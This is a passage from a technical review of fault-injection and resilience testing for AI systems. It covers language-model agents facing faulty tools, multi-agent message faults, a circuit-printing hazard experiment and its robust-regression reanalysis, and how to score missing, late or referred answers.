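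An ordinary circuit breaker would have missed the same failure, because it counts error messages and the retriever sent none. The researchers recommend that circuit breakers for AI systems also monitor output quality.

### Faulty tool calls and model size

Iannillo and colleagues studied the boundary between agent and tool more closely. They used six kinds of fault, in proportions taken from the bug reports described earlier:

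| Fault | What the agent receives | Share of mix |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Explicit error | An error message | 71% |
| Incorrect output | A result with about a third of its words replaced | 14% |
| No response | Nothing, because the call never returns | 8% |
| Invalid output | Data of the wrong type | 4% |
| Delayed response | The normal result, 30 seconds late | 2% |
| Minor mistake | A result with small changes to 8% of its words | 1% |

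Another language model judged the agents' work. Its average score for task completion fell from 8.08 out of 10 without faults to 3.23 with them. The share of runs that finished fell only from 98% to 93%, so a tester who measured only that share would have missed most of the damage.

Scores fell by 19% on unit conversion, which a language model can often do from memory, but by 97% on a task that needed live data about video games.

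All but nine of the 1,905 faults that the proxy injected were permanent, so retrying the same tool rarely helped, but agents often retried anyway. In the reasoning records that the researchers examined, no agent correctly worked out whether a fault was permanent or temporary.

The scoring may also exaggerate the harm. One agent explained that it could not reach a map service and offered to try another approach, and it scored zero. Another converted units from memory without calling any tool and scored 9.3. A user might well prefer the first agent's honest refusal to an answer with no evidence behind it.

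Iannillo and colleagues conclude that larger models are not more fault-tolerant. They compared two open models from the same family, with about 20 billion and 120 billion parameters, by measuring the share of its fault-free score that each model kept under faults. The estimated difference was −0.01, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.39 to 0.37. Since a share of 1 means no loss, this interval is wide enough to include a large advantage for either model. The experiment therefore found no evidence that size helps, but it did not rule out a benefit.

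The larger model's lower completion rate is also inconclusive. About half of the gap was present without faults, and the larger model encountered more faults per run (4.6, compared with 3.9 for the smaller model). When it did finish under faults, its answers scored slightly higher, at 3.68 against 3.26.

The software around the model may matter more than the model's size. The researchers ran both models in three agent frameworks, which control how an agent plans, calls tools and receives errors. Agents in LangChain lost about 4.3 points under faults, and agents in the other two frameworks lost roughly 0.9 points more. Both estimates are uncertain, and agents in one of these frameworks made many more tool calls and so encountered more faults. In the framework that made a new plan after each round of calls, agents switched to another tool after 68% of faults, while in the other two they most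 often stopped calling tools and wrote an answer.

### Outages and plausible wrong answers

An outage usually produces an error message or a missed deadline, whereas a wrong answer in the right format can cause a silent failure.

Measuring the damage from each type of fault takes many runs. In *ReliabilityBench*, agents succeeded in only four more runs with timeouts (79 of 80) than with rate limits (75 of 80), where a service refuses requests that come too often.

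Zhou and colleagues had far more data. They applied 15,882 faults to messages between agents, using 100 tasks that included online shopping, office work and fixing software. Overall, 80% of the runs failed. The failure rate varied fairly little between types of fault, from 73% when a message missed its deadline to 86% when part of its content was missing. The share of failures that came with no immediate warning varied much more:

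| Fault | Failures without warning |
| --- | --- |
| Part of the content missing | 76.2% |
| Content changed | 26.3% |
| Old message delivered again | 10.0% |
| Request for work lost | 2.3% |
| Message carrying evidence lost | 0% |
| Deadline missed | 0% |

These percentages come from the 8,335 failures with complete records, about two-thirds of the total. In one example, a message arrived in a valid format but without three required pieces of evidence. The agent assigned to verify the evidence accepted the message, and the task failed later.

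The most harmful fault depended on the task. In one layout of agents, changed content caused 99.6% of shopping runs to fail but 3.1% of software runs. Missing content caused 53% of shopping runs and all the software runs to fail. The software tasks required explicit evidence for the final decision, and a partial message could leave that evidence out. In the shopping tasks, changed evidence could make the final check reject the right action after the agent had already carried it out.

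In two of the three layouts, the evidence had only one route to the agent that made the final decision, and about 3% of runs with faults succeeded. In the third, the agent that gathered the evidence also sent it directly to the deciding agent, and 53% succeeded. These rates include tasks that would have failed without any fault. Among runs whose matching fault-free run succeeded, faults caused about 97% to fail in the single-route layouts and 37–62% in the two-route layout, depending on the model.

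The second route raised the success rate by about 67 percentage points when a message carrying finished evidence was lost, because the evidence had already reached that route. When a fault struck before the routes divided, the gain was less than one point. Similarly, a backup server gives little protection against a faulty database if it reads from the same database as the main server.

The second route also did little to prevent silent failures, which occurred in 17.6% of runs with a single chain and 16.6% of runs with two routes. Because visible failures became much rarer, the silent share of all failures rose from about a fifth to half. Engineers who add redundancy may therefore see far fewer alarms while the system returns almost as many wrong answers.

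Zhou and colleagues tested separate protections against message faults and incomplete evidence. Resending lost messages and ignoring duplicates raised the success rate from 0% to 100% when messages were lost or repeated, but helped little when evidence was incomplete. Checking the evidence and fetching it again raised the success rate from 56% to 100% when content was missing. When the same fault also corrupted the newly fetched evidence, the single-route layout failed in all 18 runs.

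### Repeated trials and safe retries

Agents can succeed at a task once and fail at it the next time, so *ReliabilityBench* also measures how often an agent succeeds in all of several attempts. On its travel-booking tasks, with no faults injected, agents succeeded in 87.5% of single attempts but succeeded in both of two attempts only 75% of the time. If the same tasks had failed each time, both figures would have been 87.5%. If attempts were independent, an agent with an 87.5% success rate would complete a task eight times in a row only about a third of the time.

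Retrying is riskier when a tool changes something. Suppose an agent asks a payment service to send £100, and the service sends it but its reply is lost. The agent may pay twice if it tries again, and if it gives up, it doesn't know whether it has paid. Engineers often prevent duplicate payments by giving each action a unique identifier, so that the service ignores repeats. They call such an action idempotent.

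Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, tested this solution on simulated actions such as updating a support ticket. In 200 trials with crashes or repeated requests, three simpler designs each carried out the action more than once in 117 cases, while a full design with identifiers never did. Xu then removed the step in which the software checks with the target system, after a crash, whether the action took place. There were still no duplicates, but the outcome remained unknown in all 100 trials where the crash came after the action and before the software had recorded it. With that step in place, the software resolved all 100.

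The full design handled about one-seventh as many actions per second as the simplest one. Xu used only 24 constructed cases, so the counts show what each design can and cannot do but don't measure how often duplicates would occur in real use.

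## One experiment that injected hazards at all three layers

The circuit-printing experiment that Zeng and colleagues published in March 2025 is one of the few to inject hazards into the data, models and computers of the same system. Its 1,458 scenarios should allow comparisons between these layers, but the published results support few of them.

### Five simulated printers

The researchers added the four useless synthetic signals to recordings from the 95 real circuits. They took their classifiers from *Deep neural network pipelines for multivariate time series classification in smart manufacturing* (Shojaee, Zeng and colleagues, 2021), which studied the same printing process. Each pipeline creates altered copies of the training data, standardizes the signals and passes them to a neural network. Combining the options at each step gives the 128 possible configurations.

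Zeng and colleagues trained pipelines on the real data and altered the last layer of the best one to get a labelling rule for each of the five simulated printers. They then generated new signals from the 95 recordings, for example by stretching them in time, and labelled the new signals with each printer's rule. They trained pipelines for each printer and deployed the best three per printer, 15 in total, on five small computers and a cloud server.

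The tests ran without a printer, and the correct answer for each new circuit came from a neural network instead of a resistance measurement. This gave the researchers as much labelled data as they wanted, but it also made the task easier than real inspection, because the labels had no measurement error and the classifiers only had to reproduce the output of a network of the same kind. Every circuit also derives from the same 95 recordings, so thousands of simulated batches vary much less than thousands of batches from a factory.

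### Seven hazards and 1,458 scenarios

| Hazard | How the researchers injected it | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Failed sensors | Replaced signals with a constant or a trend | 0% | 10% | 20% |
| Noise | Added random noise | High signal-to-noise ratio | (not used) | Low ratio |
| Input shift | Mixed in normally distributed data | None | Low | High |
| Class imbalance | Added good circuits to the batch | 40% defective | 25% | 10% |
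| Failed pipelines | Forced one label for every circuit and doubled the computing time | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Failed computers | Disabled small computers | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Failed connections | Flooded computers with downloads and uploads | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

The noise levels follow the later paper by Wang and colleagues. Zeng and colleagues list the low ratio as level 0, probably by mistake, since that would make the noisier setting the normal one.

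With ten input signals, 10% means one failed sensor. If the researchers chose the sensor at random, it supplied one of the four useless signals 40% of the time, and in those cases the fault could hardly have mattered.

Six hazards had three levels and one had two, so the full factorial design had 3⁶ × 2 = 1,458 scenarios. Each scenario had five tasks, for a total of 7,290 tasks. In each task, a computer labelled one batch of circuits from one printer. Because hazards occur only occasionally in real factories, the researchers applied them to at most two of the five tasks in each scenario.

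The number of useful tests is much smaller than these totals. According to the paper, a task could not finish if a computer or connection failed. Only 3⁴ × 2 = 162 scenarios have neither failure, and one of those has no hazard. Each of the other 161 has at most two affected tasks, so at most 322 tasks can have finished with a hazard in the data or the pipelines. Most of those tasks had about three hazards at once. Failed sensors are the only hazard in just two scenarios, or at most four tasks.

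### Diagnosing the cause from runtime data

Zeng and colleagues also built a program to identify which hazards had affected a task. It received nine performance scores (the accuracy, precision and F1 of each of the three pipelines) and six measurements the computer recorded throughout the task: processor load, processor temperature, memory use, download speed, upload speed and the amount of data sent.

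The program compresses the performance scores into 16 numbers and the runtime measurements into another 16. Tasks vary in length, so part of the network sums information across the whole recording to give each task the same number of values. An "attention head" for each hazard then weights the 32 numbers by their relevance to that hazard, and a small network predicts whether the hazard was present.

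The researchers compared this program with a version that has only one attention head, and with XGBoost and random forest, two standard methods that combine many decision trees. The table gives the F1 scores for the diagnosis, averaged over five splits of the data into training and test sets:

| Hazard | One head per hazard | Single head | XGBoost | Random forest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
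| Failed sensors | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.62 |
| Noise | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.56 |
| Input shift | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| Class imbalance | 0.94 | 0.71 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Failed pipelines | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.89 | 0.95 |

The new program had the highest score outright for only two hazards, failed sensors and noise, and its lead over XGBoost on noise was small. According to the paper's text, the tree methods diagnosed distribution change and class imbalance best. The tables instead show class imbalance and failed pipelines, so the labels may be wrong in either the text or the tables.

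The high score for failed pipelines may be largely due to how the researchers simulated the failure. They doubled the computing time of every failed pipeline, so computing time alone could have identified the failures. A real network that labels every circuit the same way might run at normal speed. Class imbalance is also easy to detect from these inputs, because precision and F1 change with prevalence.

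Failed sensors and noise are harder to diagnose, since a processor's temperature is little help in telling whether a gas-flow reading is stuck. The program must therefore have relied mainly on the nine performance scores. Calculating those requires the correct labels, so a factory would have to measure the resistance of each batch before running the diagnosis. Giving the program the sensor signals would be more practical, because a stuck sensor often shows up as a flat line.

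Computer and connection failures were easy to tell from the others because they produced no performance scores. The two tree methods distinguished these failures from each other with F1 scores between 0.89 and 0.92.

Engineers who run web services have studied this kind of diagnosis on a larger scale. *Anomaly Detection and Root Cause Analysis for Microservice Systems* (2026) describes RCAEval, a benchmark by Pham, Zhang and colleagues that includes 735 failures and 15 existing methods for comparison. The failures come from three systems, each made of many small cooperating programs. *TORAI* (2026) uses a ticket-booking system with 64 such programs. The researchers injected six faults, including memory leaks, network delays and lost packets, and repeated each one three times in each targeted program. Diagnosis there means finding the program at fault. Some methods trace failures along a map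 of which programs call which, so they miss any program the map leaves out.

The factory diagnosis is less specific. It can show that a sensor has failed, but not which one or how badly, so a technician would still have to check all of them.

### Two recoveries

To test recovery, Zeng and colleagues responded to two diagnosed hazards and calculated their resilience measures except recovery efficiency, which their sampling was too coarse to measure.

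| | Data hazard | Pipeline hazard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Remedy | Replaced printer 1's data with printer 5's | Switched to printer 3's pipelines |
| Failure duration | 665 seconds | 711 seconds |
| Performance retention | 0.598 | 0.759 |
| Restoration rate | 0.822 | 0.897 |

The researchers conclude from the last two rows that the data hazard was more severe, but each column describes a single episode. The paper doesn't give the level of either hazard or say whether the data hazard was a failed sensor, noise, a shift or an imbalance. A different hazard level or printer could easily have reversed the order. By comparison, the testbed results in *Compound AI System Reliability* are averages over 100 runs of each scenario, with 95% confidence intervals.

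The failure durations are also hard to interpret. A task took 360 seconds on average, so both failures lasted about as long as two tasks. The pipeline failure might have spanned only one task, since doubling a task's computing time would make it last about 720 seconds. A faster repair might not have shortened either measured duration, because the curve could change only when a task finished.

Neither episode has a control run without the remedy. In the main experiment, at least three of every five tasks had no hazard, so performance would often have recovered at the next task without any remedy. If these episodes followed the same pattern, the remedy may have contributed little to the recovery. Replaying the same tasks with the hazard still present and no remedy would show how much it contributed.

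#### A failure above the failure threshold

A failure lasts only while performance is below the minimum, which the researchers set at 0.75 for the data episode. They give no other value for the pipeline episode. If the same minimum applied to both, the average of 0.759 given for the pipeline failure must include some time when performance was above the minimum.

The choice of performance measure may explain the mild drop. The curve shows the F1 score of whichever of the three pipelines did best on each task. The experiment never disabled more than two of them, so there was always at least one working pipeline to score. A factory couldn't pick the best pipeline this way, because it would need the correct labels to identify it.

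A failed pipeline might have produced the best score. The paper doesn't state which class counts as positive. If good circuits are the positive class, a pipeline that passes every circuit has an F1 of 0.75 when 60% of the batch is good and 0.95 when 90% is good.

#### Whether the original task recovered

A more basic problem with the data remedy is that it left printer 1's circuits without reliable labels. Printer 1's classifier was supposed to find the defective ones. After the system switched to clean data from printer 5, the computing service recovered and the F1 score rose, but signals from printer 5 can't show which of printer 1's circuits are defective.

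The researchers could have tested recovery of the original task by scoring the system on printer 1's circuits throughout. Useful remedies would then include using a classifier that works without the failed sensor, or measuring the resistance of every affected circuit until someone repairs the sensor.

The pipeline remedy is more convincing because printer 3's pipelines can label the original circuits, although they had learned a slightly different rule, which may be why performance did not fully recover. The researchers chose the replacement printer by comparing last-layer parameters. These parameters are an unusually good guide to similarity in this simulation because the printers' labelling rules differ only in the last layer. Real printers differ in worn nozzles and batches of ink, so a factory would have to judge their similarity from data.

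Even by the paper's own measure, a restoration rate of 0.822, F1 in the data episode was about 18% lower after the failure than before it. Since F1 can't exceed 1, it averaged at most 0.82 afterwards, not far above the minimum of 0.75.

Zeng and colleagues did not show a recovery from a failed computer or connection, because each of their curves follows a single computer and they planned for the cloud server to move the task to another one. A curve of batches completed by the whole system would have shown the move.

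### The reanalysis

Wang, Jin and Kang published a new analysis of the experiment in September 2025. Jin had also worked on the original. The new analysis used regression to measure how the hazards affect two outcomes, the F1 score and the time taken to label a batch. Regression estimates how much each hazard adds to or subtracts from an outcome when the other hazards stay the same.

The reanalysis leaves out all the data on failed computers and connections, on the grounds that any such failure stopped the system completely. This is puzzling because at least one small computer and the cloud server should still have been working, and the cloud server was supposed to reassign interrupted tasks. Without these data, the reanalysis can't compare infrastructure failures with the other hazards.

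The two papers also report different amounts of data. Zeng and colleagues describe 7,290 tasks, while Wang and colleagues analyse 14,901 observations and don't explain the difference. They may have used a separate row for each of the three pipelines, since 14,901 is 3 × 4,967. That would mean 2,323 of the 7,290 tasks did not finish. This number is plausible because 1,296 scenarios include an infrastructure failure, and one or two failed tasks in each would total between 1,296 and 2,592. Neither paper confirms this explanation.

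If this explanation is right, the three rows from each task share the same circuits and hazards. Wang and colleagues split the rows at random into training and test sets, so many tasks would have had rows in both, which would have made the test easier than predicting the results of new tasks.

#### How the weights work

Ordinary regression chooses the estimates that minimize the sum of squared errors. Squaring gives extreme results a lot of influence, because an error of 0.5 counts 100 times as much as an error of 0.05. Lasso, a common variant, adds a penalty for large estimates, which sets many of the small ones to exactly zero.

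Wang and colleagues wanted a method that extreme results would affect less. Their version, DPD-Lasso, gives each observation a weight that depends on how badly the current model predicts it:

1. Fit an ordinary regression or lasso, and calculate σ², the average squared error.
2. Give each observation a weight proportional to exp(−αr²/2σ²), where r is its error and α controls how sharply the weights fall.
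3. Fit a lasso with these weights, and recalculate σ².
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the results stop changing.

When α is 0, all the weights are equal and the method is an ordinary lasso. When α is 1, an observation whose error is three times σ gets about 1% of the weight of one with no error.

Suppose five tasks have F1 scores of 0.78, 0.80, 0.81, 0.82 and 0.10, and the analyst wants a typical value. With α at 1 and no lasso penalty, the method gives these results:

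| Stage | Share of weight on the 0.10 task | Estimated F1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary average | 20% | 0.66 |
| After one reweighting | 3.7% | 0.78 |
| After the results settle | 2.0% | 0.79 |

The outlier never loses all its influence, because step 3 calculates σ² without weights, so the outlier keeps σ² large and makes its own error look less extreme. An earlier paper, *Robust and Sparse Regression via γ-divergence* (Kawashima and Fujisawa, 2016), uses the same kind of weights but also applies them when calculating σ². In this example, that would reduce the outlier's weight to practically zero.

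#### Two clusters and two minima

Wang and colleagues argue that their procedure must converge because their loss, the quantity it tries to minimize, is convex. A convex loss is shaped like a bowl, so it can't have two separate low points. Without the lasso penalty, the loss is

Q = −log[average of exp(−αr²/2σ²)].

Suppose half the tasks have an F1 of 0.2 and half have 0.8, with α at 1 and σ held at 0.1. An estimate of 0.2 fits the first half perfectly and gives a Q of about 0.69, and by symmetry an estimate of 0.8 gives the same Q. An estimate of 0.5 is off by 0.3 on every task and gives a Q of 4.5. A convex function can't be higher at the midpoint than at both ends, so this loss is not convex. It has one minimum near each cluster, and a small lasso penalty would not remove either.

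Kawashima and Fujisawa (2018) state in *Robust and Sparse Regression in GLM by Stochastic Optimization* that a closely related loss is non-convex, so they could not rely on the usual convergence results. Theory exists for such cases, including in *MM for Penalized Estimation* (Zhu Wang, 2019), but an algorithm may converge on a non-convex loss without reaching its lowest point.

The result therefore depends on the starting point. Starting from the ordinary average of the two clusters, 0.5, the procedure of Wang and colleagues gives every task the same weight and stays at 0.5, although no task scored close to that. A severe hazard might well cause half of a set of tasks to collapse in this way. Kawashima and Fujisawa instead started their 2016 method from the result of another robust regression. Ghosh and Majumdar (2018), in *Ultrahigh-dimensional Robust and Efficient Sparse Regression using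 Non-Concave Penalized Density Power Divergence*, do the same and note that their results depend on the starting values.

Ghosh and Majumdar also keep parts of the loss that depend on σ, which Wang and colleagues drop as if they were constant. Without these parts, making σ larger lowers Q, so the loss has no best value of σ. The procedure avoids this by setting σ² to the average squared error, but it then no longer minimizes the loss in the paper. The weights can still be useful, but these problems mean that an analyst has to try several starting points and check that they lead to the same answer.

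#### Comparison with ordinary lasso

Wang and colleagues first tested their method, DPD-Lasso, on simulated data with 1,000 observations and 50 predictors, half of which had no effect. To create outliers, they shifted some of the predictors and the outcome by 20 units in 0%, 5% or 10% of the observations. With no outliers, lasso and DPD-Lasso predicted about equally well, but DPD-Lasso made many more mistakes about which predictors mattered. With outliers, lasso became much worse on every measure while DPD-Lasso remained stable. DPD-Lasso was slightly more accurate than SparseLTS, an existing method that ignores the observations with the largest errors.

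Kawashima and Fujisawa found a similar advantage for their 2016 method. In one simulation with 10% outliers, its prediction error on clean test data was 0.56, compared with 3.04 for lasso and a best possible value of 0.5. Such methods work when the outliers are mistakes in the data.

On the factory data, Wang and colleagues trained each method on 70% of the observations, tested it on the rest and repeated this 100 times. DPD-Lasso had a lower prediction error than lasso and SparseLTS for both F1 and labelling time.

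The win over lasso is surprising. With more than 10,000 training observations and only 20 predictors, ordinary regression should come very close to the lowest squared error that any linear formula can achieve on similar data. A method that gives less weight to extreme results would normally do slightly worse by this measure. The lasso penalty may have been too strong, or the test may have treated outliers differently, but the paper does not explain the gap.

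#### The missing effect sizes

The abstract describes the method as "accurately quantifying hazard impacts", but the paper reports only prediction errors. It doesn't show how much F1 falls when two sensors fail, or whether noise does more harm than a shift in the inputs. The regression must have produced such estimates, and a table of them with confidence intervals would have been more useful to a factory than the comparison of methods.

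Those estimates would still need careful reading, because the outliers in a fault-injection experiment may be the failures the tester wants to find. Suppose a hazard leaves F1 at 0.80 in 90% of tasks but cuts it to 0.10 in the rest. The average is 0.73, but a regression that down-weights outliers would give a figure close to 0.80 and make the hazard look nearly harmless. Reporting the ordinary average, the robust estimate and the share of tasks below the minimum would show both the typical effect and the severe failures.

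## Comparing degradation across layers

A factory that can afford only one improvement might have to choose between better sensors, a spare pipeline and a spare fog node. Fault injection gives each hazard a score, but comparing the raw scores can be misleading.

One reason is that severity scales, as with sensor faults, have no common unit. In the circuit-printing experiment, level 2 meant a low signal-to-noise ratio for one hazard and the loss of two of five computers for another. Hazards also do different kinds of damage, since noise makes a classifier give wrong labels while a dead computer stops it from giving any.

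The same defect can be obvious in one setting and go unnoticed in another. In *LLM-PRISM*'s simulations, GPU defects tended to crash training in number formats with a narrow range and to degrade the model silently in other formats.

*AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) compares twelve faults on one scale by changing what tools return to language-model agents. Mazumder and Lia tested five agent configurations on ten scenarios per fault and counted the passes. The agents averaged 8.6 passes out of ten for timeouts and 9.4 for error messages, but 5.0 for outdated data and 4.2 for empty results. Mazumder and Lia wrote the scenarios for silent data faults themselves and treat this gap as a hypothesis.

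An agent passes a timeout scenario in the test by reporting that the tool failed instead of inventing a result, even if the user gets no answer. The scale therefore compares how well agents recognize and report faults, not how much useful work they still do.

### Missing answers

Suppose a classifier normally labels 95 of every 100 circuits correctly, and noise lowers that to 80. In a separate test, losing a computer leaves 20 of 100 circuits unlabelled. The classifier labels the other 80 with its usual accuracy and gets 76 right.

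Accuracy on completed tasks is 0.80 with noise and 0.95 with a lost computer, so noise is worse by this measure. If unlabelled circuits count as wrong, losing the computer is worse, because its accuracy drops to 0.76 while accuracy with noise is still 0.80.

An engineer can use accuracy on completed tasks to check whether the classifier itself has degraded. Accuracy on all tasks suits a customer who needs every circuit checked. Which hazard harms the factory more depends on the cost of a missing label relative to a wrong one. Noise produces 20 wrong labels, and the lost computer produces 4 wrong and 20 missing. If a missing label costs a fraction c of a wrong one, the two hazards do equal harm when 4 + 20c = 20, or c = 0.8. A technician can probably measure an unlabelled circuit for much less than 80% of the cost of shipping a defective one, so noise would be worse.

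Benchmarks for AI agents handle missing results in different ways:

| Benchmark or study | Failure of the infrastructure | Timeout |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *SpatialBench* (2025) | A crashed run counts as a failure | Counts as a failure if the agent exceeds its step limit |
| *Group of Skills* (2026) | Left out of the average | Counts as a failure |
| *Accelerate Bench* (2026) | The run continues or a new one replaces it | Counts as a failure |
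| *InfraBench* (2026) | Retried if it happens before the agent starts work | Graded on the state the agent left behind |

Replacing interrupted runs makes sense when comparing agents. *Accelerate Bench* replaced 341 runs that ended because of failed API calls or infrastructure faults. In a resilience test, however, an infrastructure failure may be the hazard the tester injected. Excluding or repeating those runs then discards the result, as happened when Wang and colleagues removed computer and connection failures from the factory data. Only accidental failures of the test equipment justify a new run.

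If some results are missing for unknown reasons, a tester can calculate the lowest and highest possible scores. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studied why agents fail on Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks done by typing commands on a computer. It excluded about 27% of the trials as infrastructure failures. An agent that passed 60% of the remaining trials could have passed anywhere from 44% to 71% of the full set. In *From Evidence to Action* (2026), only 11 of 2,073 runs in a set of additional experiments had no score, so the range of possible scores was about half a percentage point wide.

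*Benchy* (2026), a proposed format for AI benchmarks, stores each run's status separately from its score. A valid but wrong answer gets a zero, while a crash gets a blank score and an error label. Crashes still count as zero in the overall average, but anyone who prefers another rule can recalculate the average from the records.

### Late answers

The harm from a late answer depends on what happens during the wait. If a circuit has already left the inspection station, a correct label may be useless, so a strict deadline is appropriate. The scoring must also reflect what the system does at the deadline. In one experiment in *Late but Valuable* (2026), the system could ask a language model for a second answer. When the second answer was late, the system used the first if it was valid and on time, and otherwise rejected the sample. The paper measures value as the gain over rejection, so a decision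 with no timely answer scores zero.

A graded penalty makes sense when a person is waiting for a reply, because a short delay may annoy them but they can still use the answer. *StreamReady* (2026), which tests question answering on live video, lowers the score gently as a correct answer gets later. It penalizes answers more sharply if they come before the relevant evidence appears.

In a control system, the previous decision stays in force until a new one arrives. If conditions change every ten seconds and each new decision takes 2.4 seconds to arrive, the equipment follows an outdated decision 24% of the time. *StreamDecisionBench* (2026) scores decisions over the time they are in force. One language model, with a median response time of 2.44 seconds, scored 89.9% without time pressure and 45.5% under this rule. Another, which answered in 0.23 seconds, lost 3.9 points.

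An agent can complete a task and still run out of time. Terminal-Bench grades whatever an agent has left on the computer when time runs out, and Buchanan and colleagues found that 11.8% of timed-out trials passed. They also ran GPT-5.4 in two harnesses, the programs that connect a model to its tools. At the standard time limit, the model scored about 20 percentage points higher in one harness than in the other. When the limit was up to 32 times as long, most of the gap disappeared. A hazard that only slows an agent down could therefore look severe under a short time limit and harmless under a longer one.

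### Safe refusals

A classifier that recognizes a noisy signal might refer the circuit to a technician instead of guessing. If a referral scores the same as a wrong label, guessing can only improve the score. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) recommends telling the model how confident it must be to answer and setting the penalty for wrong answers to match. Suppose a right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns zero and a wrong answer loses k points. Answering then raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above k/(k + 1), which is 50% for a penalty of 1 and 90% for a penalty of 9. The paper pairs a 75% target with a penalty of 2, but by this formula the penalty should be 3.

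The table compares these cases for 100 circuits. In the slow-network case, all 100 labels arrive but 20 miss the deadline. In the last case, the classifier refers the 25 circuits for which its confidence is lowest and labels 73 of the other 75 correctly. In the cost column, each wrong label counts as 1 and each missing, late or referred label counts as 0.2.

| Condition | Right and on time | Wrong | Missing, late or referred | Accuracy on timely labels | Accuracy on all circuits | Cost |
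| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No hazard | 95 | 5 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 5 |
| Noise | 80 | 20 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 20 |
| Lost computer | 76 | 4 | 20 | 0.95 | 0.76 | 8 |
| Slow network | 76 | 4 | 20 | 0.95 | 0.76 | 8 |
| Noise, with referrals | 73 | 2 | 25 | 0.97 | 0.73 | 7 |

Referrals lower the noisy classifier's accuracy on all circuits, but they remove most of the damage when it is measured by cost. A cost-based rule suits systems where a person or a backup can take over. If neither is available, a rule based on accuracy across all tasks is more suitable.

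A tester should also report the share of refusals with and without the hazard, because a classifier that refers every circuit makes no mistakes but classifies nothing. Removing tasks that models refuse can hide this information. According to the Terminal-Bench 4.0 announcement, most of the remaining errors were refusals or answers that exceeded the output limit, and the maintainers removed two tasks because of refusals. Removing them makes the benchmark a cleaner measure of ability, but users may still encounter such refusals.

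### Expected loss

Even with a suitable scoring rule, the depth of a drop shows only part of the harm. A factory also needs to know how often each hazard occurs and how long it lasts:

expected loss = events per month × drop in accuracy × hours per event

One unit equals one hour with accuracy 1.0 lower than normal. In this example, a node failure stops all labelling, and missing labels count as wrong.

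| Hazard | Events per month | Drop in accuracy | Hours per event | Expected loss per month |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Noise | 2 | 0.15 | 6 | 1.8 |
| Silent pipeline fault | 0.5 | 0.40 | 24 | 4.8 |
| Node failure | 0.1 | 0.95 | 2 | 0.19 |

The node failure causes the largest drop but the smallest expected loss, because it is rare and engineers fix it quickly. At 600 circuits an hour, the system loses an expected 1,080 correct labels a month to noise, 2,880 to the pipeline fault and 114 to the node failure.

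This ranking is less certain than it looks. Suppose the rates come from ten months of records with 20 noise events, 5 pipeline faults and 1 node failure. If events occur independently at a steady rate, the 95% confidence intervals for expected loss are about 1.1 to 2.8 for noise, 1.6 to 11.2 for the pipeline fault and 0.005 to 1.1 for the node failure. The node failure probably belongs last, since it would have to happen almost once a month to match the expected loss from noise. The order of noise and the pipeline fault could easily be wrong. If the true rate of pipeline faults is one every six months, their expected loss is 1.6, slightly below that of noise.

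Repair times matter just as much. The pipeline fault's expected loss would fall to 0.8 if better monitoring cut its duration from 24 hours to 4, but would rise to about 20 if the fault went unnoticed for 4.2 days, the average for silent failures in the incident reports described earlier.

Multiplying averages can introduce another error, because deeper failures may also last longer. When Altenbernd and colleagues injected faults into the training of a language model, longer faults caused both a larger rise in the model's error and a slower recovery. Suppose half of the pipeline faults lower accuracy by 0.1 for 4 hours and the other half lower it by 0.7 for 44 hours. The average drop is still 0.4 and the average duration is still 24 hours, but the expected loss is 7.8 a month, not 4.8. It is safer to calculate the loss for each event and then average.

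Their results also show that the harm per fault can depend on how often faults occur. The model's final error was 7.38 with faults at every training step, 4.77 with faults at one step in ten, 4.33 at one in a hundred and 4.30 at one in a thousand. When faults were rarer, the model had time to recover between them. A tester who measures only one isolated fault may therefore underestimate the damage from a rapid series.

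### Interactions between layers

Adding up expected losses also assumes that hazards don't affect each other. Suppose a system with several pipelines has a baseline accuracy of 0.92. Noise alone lowers it to 0.84, and losing one pipeline without noise lowers it to 0.88. These drops of 0.08 and 0.04 add up to 0.12, so the predicted accuracy with both hazards is 0.80. If the measured accuracy is 0.62, the interaction accounts for a further drop of 0.18. This could happen if the pipelines vote on each label, because noise makes them disagree more often while the lost pipeline leaves fewer votes to resolve the disagreements.

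An interaction is harder to measure than a single drop because its estimate combines the errors of four results. With 100 separate tasks in each of the four conditions, the 95% confidence interval for the interaction of 0.18 would run from about 0.03 to 0.33. Using the same tasks in every condition would usually narrow the interval.

Sobolewski, Parashar and colleagues (2026), in *What Would Removing This Corruption Change?*, studied a different kind of interaction in OpenVLA, a model that turns camera images and instructions into robot movements. Poor lighting alone made it fail in 85% of simulated episodes, and a changed camera angle alone in 96%. With both present, the researchers estimated that fixing the lighting would lower the risk of failure by only 0.04, fixing the camera angle by only 0.19, and fixing both by 0.86. Because either problem alone made most attempts fail, an engineer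 who fixed one and saw little improvement might wrongly conclude that it had been harmless. For another robot model in the study, π0.5, the effects were mostly additive.

Interactions matter more in service when hazards often coincide. Suppose noise and a lost pipeline are each present for 12 hours of a 720-hour month. If they occur independently, they overlap for about 0.2 hours, and the extra drop of 0.18 adds 0.04 to the monthly loss. If an overheated cabinet always causes both, they overlap for all 12 hours and the interaction adds 2.2. Testers should therefore prioritize combinations with a shared cause. *SREGym* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that repair online services, includes such correlated failures and requires the agent to trace the symptoms to their source.

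### Assigning a fault to a layer

A fault often starts in one layer and appears in another. When a network drops sensor messages, preprocessing software may fill the gap by repeating the last good reading. The classifier then receives a flat signal and mislabels the circuit. An engineer looking at the classifier's inputs would think the sensor was stuck, although it works. *Denial of Deadline* (2026) describes a similar case in video tracking, where a program discards results from a cloud model that arrive too late, so a delay in the cyber-physical layer lowers tracking accuracy.

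Counting the dropped messages as both a network fault and missing data would include the same wrong labels twice in the total loss. *CEDAR-42001* (Surve, Shabtai and Elovici, 2026) presents a method for auditing AI systems that control physical equipment. It avoids double counting by assigning each finding to one primary layer and including only that layer in the totals. It records any other layers as secondary and uses a separate "cross-layer" category when no single layer fits.

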